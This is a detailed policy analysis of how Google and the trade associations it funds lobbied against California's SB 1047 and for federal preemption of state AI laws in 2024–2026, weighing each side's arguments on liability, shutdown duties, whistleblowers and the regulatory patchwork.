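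The Markup reports that opponents focused on the bill's testing and safety requirements. They argued that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage open-source releases. The Markup attributes these arguments to opponents in general, so they reflect Google's side of the debate but not necessarily what Google itself wrote.

The bill's text gave little support to the argument about startups. A company had duties as a developer only if it trained a model with more than $100 million of computing power or fine-tuned a covered model on a very large scale, which in the final bill meant spending more than $10 million. Supporters said the bill wouldn't cover the vast majority of startups. A startup could still suffer indirectly if it depended on a free model that a larger company decided not to release. That would have depended on how developers of open models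 reacted. Meta, which had more at stake there than Google, argued that the bill would discourage releases like its own Llama models.

Google could have afforded the testing. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, already had a Frontier Safety Framework, which Anthropic described as broadly similar in spirit to the protocols in the bill. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing such frameworks. Anthropic had applied its own policy to two major product launches and considered it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. Anthropic's concern was that the state would enforce standards before anyone knew the best practices. When it first applied its own policy, it found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it.

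This is a stronger objection than cost, and the August amendments only partly addressed it. Critics said "reasonable care" still required too much confidence that nobody could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the standard didn't demand certainty and that existing law already applied it to AI developers. Wiener argued that safety commitments should be binding because a company's promises depend on its management. "We don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years," he said at legislative hearings.

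Critics of the shutdown requirement had a better case before the June amendments than after them. CalChamber said that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held responsible for uses they couldn't control. Even the earlier definition covered only machines in the custody or control of the original developer or a cluster operator, so it applied to a copy running on a commercial cluster but probably not to one on a stranger's laptop. The June amendments limited the requirement to derivatives that the developer controlled, which met most of the objection.

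The claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software was mostly wrong. It appeared in a letter that Y Combinator circulated and more than 130 startup founders signed. The bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, not to fail to foresee misuse. Although Wiener disputed the claim, he removed the perjury penalty in August.

Critics and supporters also disagreed about who should be liable when someone misuses a model, and no amendment could satisfy everyone. CalChamber thought liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech." Anthropic made a more careful argument for developers' liability. Courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because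 the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is convincing for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but less so for one that other people can download and retrain, because it takes little fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour.

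Some opponents also thought Congress should act instead of California. CalChamber complained that the bill would be inconsistent with federal rules. By 2025 Google was endorsing federal preemption and a light national framework, but the sentence quoted from its 2024 letter doesn't mention Congress. Wiener told the founders at Y Combinator that he had no confidence in federal action. He also pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

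After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain. Google doesn't appear to have made a similar statement. The amendments may not have included the changes it wanted.

### Whistleblowers and employees

The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had barely discussed the bill's whistleblower protections, even in their long letters to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on the protections. The June version barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the attorney general about suspected violations, and from retaliating against those who did. Developers also had to tell employees working on covered models about these rights. Legislators expanded the protections over the summer, and by August the bill also covered reports to the state labor commissioner.

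Whistleblower protection was an awkward subject for Google. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many AI risks aren't yet regulated. Google employees had called for better protection in 2021, after the company fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, helped add the bill's whistleblower protections because industry insiders had reported feeling silenced by non-disclosure agreements.

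Google may have had no objection to the whistleblower provisions, or it may have preferred not to argue publicly against its own employees. Although Anthropic supported whistleblower protection in principle, it called the draft too broad and warned that employees might leak trade secrets for reasons unrelated to safety. It also wanted to exclude contractors, a category it thought might include food vendors. Legislators later removed contractors from the protections in SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in 2025.

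Some Google staff publicly supported SB 1047. On 9 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking him to do so. Signing was risky for current employees, particularly at companies that opposed the bill. But the total combines five companies and includes people who had left, so it doesn't show how common support was within Google DeepMind.

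Former senior Google staff disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. In arguing for regulation, the privacy committee noted that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it didn't commit him to supporting SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, though he credited it in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

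## The trade associations' campaign against SB 1047

Trade associations sent at least eight letters against SB 1047 between March and September 2024, and groups that Google funds organised most of the letters. Google registered as "oppose unless amended", but the associations mostly opposed the bill outright, first in the Senate, then in the Assembly, and finally in letters asking Governor Newsom to veto it.

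### Letters to the Senate

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on its own on 11 March. Todd O'Boyle, who ran its technology policy work, complained that the bill regulated the developers of frontier models instead of "problematic users, or even problematic applications". Under the March version, developers had to consider before training a model whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that outside experts might later bring out by fine-tuning. O'Boyle thought this was effectively impossible.

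O'Boyle also argued that the bill favoured the largest AI companies. It treated models derived from existing ones more leniently than new models, so he expected fewer startups to train their own. Google is one of the companies that would have benefited. He also praised CalCompute, the proposed public alternative to commercial cloud services like Google's. Both points support Chamber of Progress's claim that its corporate partners don't control its positions, but only weakly, because they appeared in a letter against a bill that Google also opposed.

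CalChamber (2024) led a coalition letter to the same committee on 26 March. The coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May, in a letter that SIIA (2024) published. On 6 September, it asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its membership grew from eight organisations to ten and then fourteen.

| Coalition letters signed | Organisations |
|---|---|
| March, May and September | Association of National Advertisers, CalChamber, CCIA, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association, TechNet |
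| March and May | California Manufacturers and Technology Association, SIIA |
| May and September | California Land Title Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| September only | Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, National Association of Women Business Owners (California), National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, Tech San Diego, Technology Councils of North America |

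All sixteen are business groups, and Google funds at least five of them: CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Several of the others have no obvious stake in frontier models. Title insurers, for example, are unlikely to spend $100 million training one. Their members' interest was presumably indirect, as users of AI or as companies worried about new kinds of liability.

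In March the coalition claimed that developers would have to judge a model's safety before it existed, a catch-22 that would stop them from training frontier models at all. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that this misread the bill. Before training a model, a developer only had to determine whether it could find the model safe. If it couldn't, which the committee thought likely in most cases, it could still train the model if it took the precautions the bill required. The coalition left the catch-22 argument out of its May letter, but CalChamber was using it again by June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it.

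The May letter responded to amendments of 30 April, which had replaced the "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption". The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", and it was largely right, since the two definitions mirrored each other. It thought some other amendments made the bill worse, particularly one that allowed courts to award punitive damages. It also complained that developers would have to send monthly updates to employees who reported problems anonymously, "presumably in perpetuity". SB 53 later included a similar duty. The associations were more outspoken than Google on the bill's whistleblower provisions, which Google had barely discussed.

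Neither letter had much effect on the Senate, where only one member voted against the bill.

### Requests for a veto

Opposition to the bill had broadened by August. NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital investors, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a letter on 6 August that the bill could stifle innovation. CalChamber (2024) reported three days later that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had also sent a letter opposing it.

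The August amendments met two complaints that the coalition had made since March, about the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. SIIA acknowledged "positive changes" but still wanted the federal government to coordinate oversight. CalChamber's coalition conceded less in its *Floor Alert* (2024), a notice to legislators that shows its backers' logos instead of listing their names. The coalition wrote that no amount of clarification could fix a bill that was "broken at its core". On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it passed.

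Eight organisations then sent Newsom a joint letter, which NetChoice (2024) published. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* dates it to 27 August, the day before the Assembly passed the bill. Four signatories are business associations: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Bay Area Council, which represents employers in the San Francisco region. Of the other four, R Street Institute and TechFreedom are think tanks, Engine is a non-profit that advocates for startups, and Context Fund had published its own analysis of the bill, which the letter cites.

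The eight signatories accurately described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". But Google funds six of them, including at least two that aren't business associations.

CCIA (2024) issued its own statement on 29 August, in which its state policy director, Khara Boender, called the bill's goals "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed". The next day, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents electronics and technology companies, asked for a veto (SIIA and CTA, 2024). CalChamber (2024) made the same request on behalf of its fourteen-member coalition on 6 September.

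### How the arguments changed

CalChamber's coalition began both of its spring letters by arguing that AI safety was a federal matter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of risky models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results, and NIST was working on standards. The coalition argued that a state law with its own definitions would add cost and confusion without making anyone safer. By August it could also cite draft guidance from NIST's new AI Safety Institute.

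Not all of the associations used this argument. Chamber of Progress didn't mention federal rules in its March letter, and the signatories of the joint letter didn't ask for any. They noted approvingly that California's legislature had advanced several bills against misuse of AI. By September even CalChamber's coalition had softened. It said it would "even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on the federal standards. This is hard to reconcile with its claim in the same letter that these were global issues "warranting federal solutions". It suggests that the coalition objected more to SB 1047's requirements than to state regulation, or at least that it thought Newsom would find an alternative state policy more appealing than none.

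The federal argument also depended on measures that were easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order less than five months after the coalition had cited it to Newsom. The coalition also emphasized the voluntary safety commitments that companies had made to the White House. The Senate Judiciary Committee drew the opposite conclusion from those commitments, reasoning that Google and six other companies had already accepted safeguards similar to the bill's when they promised to test their models and protect the weights.

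The coalition's claims about liability became stronger as the bill became weaker. In March it warned that developers "may be held liable" for uses they couldn't control. In August and September it told legislators and Newsom that the bill held developers liable for "any potential harm" caused by a model built from theirs, and compared this to making engine designers automatically liable for any dangerous vehicle someone else built. But by then the bill required only reasonable care, a fault-based standard. Wiener told MLex (*Controversial California AI safety bill*, 2024) that developers wouldn't be responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one.

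The coalition gave a better example in the same letters. Someone could fine-tune a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. This might cost far less than the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Nobody knew what reasonable care would involve for a model that anyone can download. The coalition therefore had reason to worry that developers would stop releasing their largest models openly, even though it described the legal standard badly.

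The coalition's objection to shutdown duties changed less noticeably. Its original complaint was about copies of open models that developers no longer control, and the June amendments mostly resolved it. In August and September the coalition still complained about "kill switches", but now alongside the bill's rules for cloud computing companies, which it thought would drive customers to foreign providers. These rules directly affected Google's cloud business and very few of the coalition's other members. The coalition also quoted a duty to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a powerful model. This wording matches the spring version of the bill, but the privacy committee described the duty in June as assessing whether a customer intended to train one.

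The joint letter also objected to the $100 million cost test, which depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing. The signatories thought this average would be nearly impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices. The June version of the bill let developers make a reasonable estimate themselves, which would have helped in most cases but not for a model close to the threshold.

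All of the main letters argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models. No amendment could have answered this objection, because SB 1047 was a bill about models. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, the tech companies fighting the bill, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, took the same view and also wanted federal rules. The argument works well for fraud or defamation, where a court can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but much less well for mass casualties, because nobody can compensate thousands of dead people and someone prepared to release a pathogen may not care about the penalty. The developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm, and the real disagreement between the two sides was over whether it can do so at a tolerable cost.

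### The "no existential threat" claim

The joint letter's signatories told Newsom that the harms in the bill were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They added that the latest independent academic research had found that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". In March, O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress had dismissed the risks as nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". He later told reporters that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* than with the real world.

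The quotation about research comes from a press release. The letter's footnote links to ScienceDaily, which republishes universities' announcements, and the wording is almost identical to the first sentence of the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The release described a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, led by Iryna Gurevych.

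The study was about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, which led to fears that a bigger model might have dangerous skills nobody expected. Gurevych's team tested whether these abilities were really new. It used 20 models from four families and 22 tasks, according to AIwire's *Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity's Future?* (2024).

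Language models can answer questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier researchers had suggested that the models knew something about such situations, but Gurevych's team attributed the answers to in-context learning, the well-known ability of language models to complete a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The team found no sign of emergent reasoning. It concluded that in-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, explained both what the models could do and where they failed.

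The finding concerned the source of existing models' abilities, and it doesn't support the claim in the letter. SB 1047 would not have applied to any model that existed at the time, including those in the study. The researchers did expect their conclusion to hold for larger models. The release called these "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", but later models have proved that forecast wrong.

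Even if the forecast had been right, it would have been relevant to only part of the bill. The researchers accepted that people could misuse language models, and a model that merely follows instructions well could still greatly help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Their result bears more on the bill's provision about models committing serious crimes autonomously. The bill also covered incidents far short of human extinction, including cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage.

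The joint letter omits a caveat from Gurevych in the same press release: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi, whose position was closer to the signatories', said in the release that it would be premature to regulate based on perceived existential threats. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), he again urged policymakers to focus on existing problems such as fake news. The letter therefore represented Tayyar Madabushi's opinion fairly, but that opinion went well beyond what the experiments had tested.

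Some leading AI researchers disagreed with O'Boyle's "no basis in reality" claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee had answered it in the spring by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both considered the risks real and supported the bill.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. And it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also worried that it might hold back innovation in a state that, by his count, was home to 32 of the world's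 50 leading AI companies.

| Associations' argument | Who made it | Newsom's response |
|---|---|---|
| Model size is a poor measure of risk | CalChamber's coalition | Agreed |
| Regulate uses, not models | All the main letters | Partly agreed: wanted rules to consider how people use a system |
| The bill threatens California's lead in AI | CalChamber's coalition, signatories of the joint letter | Shared the concern |
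| The harms are imaginary or theoretical | Chamber of Progress, signatories of the joint letter | Disagreed that there was no problem, but wanted more evidence |
| AI safety is a federal matter | CalChamber's coalition, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Disagreed: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Developers shouldn't be liable for others' misuse | All the main letters | Didn't address it |
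| The bill would discourage open models | CalChamber's coalition | Didn't address it |

Newsom's reasoning most closely matched the coalition's on model size. The coalition had argued since March that the threshold was both too broad and too narrow, and Newsom said much the same. But if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, one obvious remedy is to regulate more developers, which the associations didn't want. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted."

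### Influence on the governor

Newsom vetoed the bill, as the associations had asked, but many other people had also asked him to. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. KQED reported heavy lobbying by industry insiders on both sides, as well as by members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. Eight Democratic members of California's congressional delegation had asked for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly criticised the bill. Newsom, a Democrat, could easily have given more weight to them than to CalChamber.

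The timing is at most suggestive of the coalition's influence on Newsom. On 17 September, eleven days after the coalition's request, he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). His remarks sound a lot like the coalition's letter. But he had already warned against over-regulating AI at a symposium in Berkeley earlier in the year, and the coalition quoted that warning back to him, so some of the resemblance may come from the lobbyists borrowing from him.

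Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom might have decided to "err on the side of caution" after hearing so many in the industry call the bill dangerous. If he was right, the number of associations opposing the bill could have mattered even if none of their arguments persuaded Newsom. The title insurers and advertisers who signed would then have helped by adding to that number.

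The associations' opposition clearly wasn't enough by itself to secure a veto, since Newsom signed SB 976, the social media law that NetChoice went on to challenge in court, in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. On SB 1047 he openly rejected two of the associations' arguments and ignored others. They probably added to the pressure on him and supplied, or at least repeated, some of the reasons he gave. The public evidence can't show that he would have signed the bill without them, and there is even less evidence of Google's share of any influence they had.

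CalChamber thanked Newsom for the veto. In its response the next day, CCIA (2024) again said SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology, an objection Newsom hadn't mentioned.

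## The 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Google had already asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, but it doesn't appear to have publicly endorsed the moratorium, which would not have replaced those laws with federal rules.

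Congress usually preempts state law by passing a law of its own, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. It had almost never overridden state laws without replacing them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Obsolete traces the idea of doing this for AI to the analyst Adam Thierer, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" while writing for R Street Institute in May 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. Google and Amazon provide some of R Street's funding.

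In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force suggested pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. Two months later its co-chair, California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing." He then became one of the main House supporters of a provision that would have preempted state AI laws without setting a federal standard.

### The moratorium in Congress

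The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote alone could have defeated the bill, said, "I would have voted no if I had known this was in there," according to AppleInsider.

Senate Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budgetary matters. A plain ban on state AI laws was unlikely to qualify, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to $500 million in new money for a federal broadband programme. A state that accepted any of this money and then enforced its AI laws could also lose its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion.

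The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what reconciliation allows, approved the provision on 21 June. By then it was worded as a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025). She reopened her decision five days later, and the next version clarified that states could turn down the new money without risking their existing funding.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorised AI use of musicians' work. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the proposal that tried to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. But it required that these laws not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", and Obsolete said the wording would probably fail to protect them.

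Blackburn then abandoned the deal. She joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the provision altogether (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. All 100 senators voted, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision once it had no chance of passing. Axios (2025) reported resistance from Republicans who valued their states' AI laws or feared for broadband grants. The rest of the bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

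### Which state laws it would have covered

The moratorium would have covered far more than frontier models. In a letter to senators, the ACLU (2025) said it would apply to AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", and would weaken protections against discrimination in housing, credit and employment. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have displaced. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that it threatened laws against deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Their opposition was public by mid-May, according to Reuters' *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* (2025).

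The moratorium would also have covered frontier AI bills, although no state had enacted one yet. California's SB 53 had passed only one chamber, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, while the US Senate was still working on the moratorium. Cruz released a version on 25 June that exempted "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection, but that exemption would not have covered a law written specifically for developers of large AI models.

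The broadband condition, however, meant that a company worried mainly about frontier bills had much less to gain from the moratorium by the end of June than in May. Obsolete calculated that total funding from the programme equalled 22 percent of the state budget in Montana but only 0.3 percent in New York. New York could easily have declined the new money and kept its AI laws, and California could probably have done the same. The House version would have blocked enforcement of both states' frontier bills, while the later Senate versions probably wouldn't have.

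### Evidence of Google's support

Google certainly supported federal preemption. It probably also supported barring state AI regulation even without a federal standard, but the evidence for this is mostly unnamed sources and an association's lobbying.

The clearest statement is in Google's March submission to the Trump administration, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which called for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" and a unified national framework. It predates the House vote by two months, so it shows what Google wanted from Congress but not what the company thought of the moratorium. It also didn't specify whether the framework had to come before preemption.

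On 18 June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate for the ten-year ban. Summaries of the article differ on who did the lobbying. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* attributes the claim about the companies' lobbyists to unnamed sources. AppleInsider attributes the lobbying to INCOMPAS, whose chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, defended the ban on the record. None of the four companies would comment.

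PYMNTS lists Google as a member of INCOMPAS. Google's own list of associations omits the group but is incomplete, so both could be right. The PYMNTS report is therefore good evidence that Google belonged to an association that openly lobbied for the proposed ban on state AI regulation, but weaker evidence that Google's own lobbyists asked for it.

The companies may have deliberately left little direct evidence of their role in the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reports that they largely left the lobbying to associations such as INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the ban but worried that asking for it would look greedy. The lobbyist said the venture capital firm a16z was responsible for the provision, but a political consultant advising the moratorium's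 opponents told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by tech companies facing bills in several states. Both of Obsolete's sources were anonymous, and neither said anything specific about Google.

Federal lobbying disclosures add little. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in January, lists the One Big Beautiful Bill Act under budget issues but doesn't identify the provisions that Google lobbied on, and the act contained tax changes that mattered to the company. Trump had signed the act six months earlier, so Google may have copied the entry from a previous report. Google listed several AI bills under science and technology, but no moratorium.

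According to Campaign for Accountability, the filings could also omit lobbying by Google's executives, because they don't formally work for the subsidiary that employs its lobbyists. Google said the arrangement complies fully with disclosure law. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, found that Alphabet and seven other companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on.

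Google continued to oppose state regulation after the Senate vote. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. On 30 November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complained on Fox News Sunday that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. According to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*, he said the United States had to "get the balance right" or risk falling behind China. Pichai was arguing for national rules, which is further evidence that Google wanted a federal standard, but the interview doesn't show that he would have accepted a ban on state rules without one.

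### How the associations differed

INCOMPAS supported the full ten-year ban. Pickering called it "the right policy at the right time" and said it was equally important in the race against China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which Google also funds, supported the provision because it would stop state and local rules that the Chamber called "confusing."

TechNet's original proposal was much narrower. On 11 March 2025, two days before Google's submission, TechNet (2025) asked the administration to consider a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development, to last "until national standards are adopted". States could still have regulated high-risk consumer uses of AI where existing law left gaps. The proposal would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not most of the laws on Public Citizen's list. For a frontier developer, it was arguably better than the Senate's version, which rich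 states could avoid by refusing the money.

TechNet also suggested that companies share information on national security threats with the federal government in exchange for federal rules that preempted restrictive state ones. The moratorium in Congress included no such bargain, but Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that TechNet was backing it by the time of the Senate vote. Anthropic, a TechNet member, publicly opposed the moratorium.

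The positions of NetChoice and CCIA on the proposal are less clear. Bloomberg Government's account of the June lobbying names neither, but it mentions INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce only as examples, so other associations could have lobbied too. NetChoice and CCIA had both opposed SB 1047, but opposition to one state's frontier bill does not show that they wanted to stop every state from enforcing any AI law.

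### Testing the patchwork argument

To support its case, TechNet cited nearly 700 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024. A year later, Pichai put the number at over 1,000. These counts make the problem look larger than it is, because they include proposals that never became law and cover every subject from deepfakes to hiring. By December 2026, only three states had enacted frontier AI laws.

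Microsoft's Fred Humphries went further and warned of "50 conflicting approaches" to AI safety and security. Strictly speaking, two laws conflict only if a company can't obey both. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of conflicting laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he didn't name any requirements that a company couldn't meet together.

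An exception in California's privacy law addresses an apparent conflict with Colorado's AI law. Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data so that they can prove they didn't discriminate, while California lets people have their data deleted, except for data that a company has to keep under another law.

The duties in the three frontier laws seem compatible too. A developer that meets the Illinois deadlines for reporting incidents also meets those in California and New York. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, but the other two states' laws don't appear to prohibit one. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed to gain support, while more modest ones that reflected industry practice had become law.

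Still, rules can be expensive to follow even when they don't conflict. If ten states each required a separate audit on a different schedule, a developer could comply with all of them but waste a lot of money doing so. Small differences in what counts as a reportable incident would also create more legal work. This is a reasonable worry about the future, particularly if more states adopt their own audit rules, as Massachusetts is considering.

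Advocates of the proposal haven't documented what differing state laws cost frontier developers. TechNet called compliance with these laws burdensome, and Google warned that fragmentation would slow AI development, but neither gave an estimate in its submission. The laws' heaviest duties apply only to large developers, and Google acknowledged in its 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, that most frontier labs already have safety frameworks like those the states require. The extra cost of following a second and third state law is therefore probably small for now.

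The patchwork argument is stronger against state laws on particular uses of AI than against those on frontier development, since laws on uses can apply to small firms with few lawyers. The argument therefore fits poorly with the position of TechNet, which wanted to pause state laws on frontier development and leave states some room to regulate high-risk uses.

Thierer has a better argument that doesn't depend on state laws differing. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* told Congress that America wouldn't have led the world in digital technology if 50 "State Computer Bureaus", or even one Californian commission, had licensed computing. According to Obsolete, companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them. If so, they may avoid a patchwork, but one state's legislature then sets policy for people in other states, who can't vote for it. SB 1047, which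 would have barred the release of some models, could well have had that effect. This is a good reason for Congress to set national rules, but a weak reason to go a decade without any.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in The New York Times. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a plan for federal action, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

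State lawmakers doubted that Congress would act. Legislators from all 50 states signed a letter, quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, that pointed to Congress's long failure to address privacy and the harms of social media. California state senator Scott Wiener told Obsolete that the businesses asking states to wait for Congress were "the same corporate actors that are making it impossible for Congress" to pass anything. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which Google also funds, urged the Senate to drop the moratorium (NCSL, 2025), so Google was helping to fund organisations on both sides.

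Congress could also reduce duplication without overriding state laws, since all three frontier laws allow states to accept an equivalent federal standard. But the states would have to agree that the standard was equivalent, and a company that wanted lighter rules would still have a reason to prefer preemption.

### The executive order and the 2026 negotiations

Republicans tried again within months. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block state enforcement. Congress didn't pass it. In December Trump issued an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The White House also directly pressured Republican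 allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

The order had its first success in court against Colorado's AI law. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The original law covered uses of AI such as hiring, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a frontier law.

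Members of Congress began to propose federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft bill in March 2026 that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. Two days later the White House published its own legislative framework. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) reported that the White House had asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new federal rulemaking agency.

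In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the most detailed bargain on frontier models. Their draft Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

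| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What federal law would provide instead |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Blackburn–Cruz version, June 2025 | AI laws in states that took the new broadband money, for five years, with some exemptions | Nothing |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risk and most laws on digital replicas | Rules on consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property |
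| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws targeting model development, for three years | Duties for large developers on catastrophic risk |

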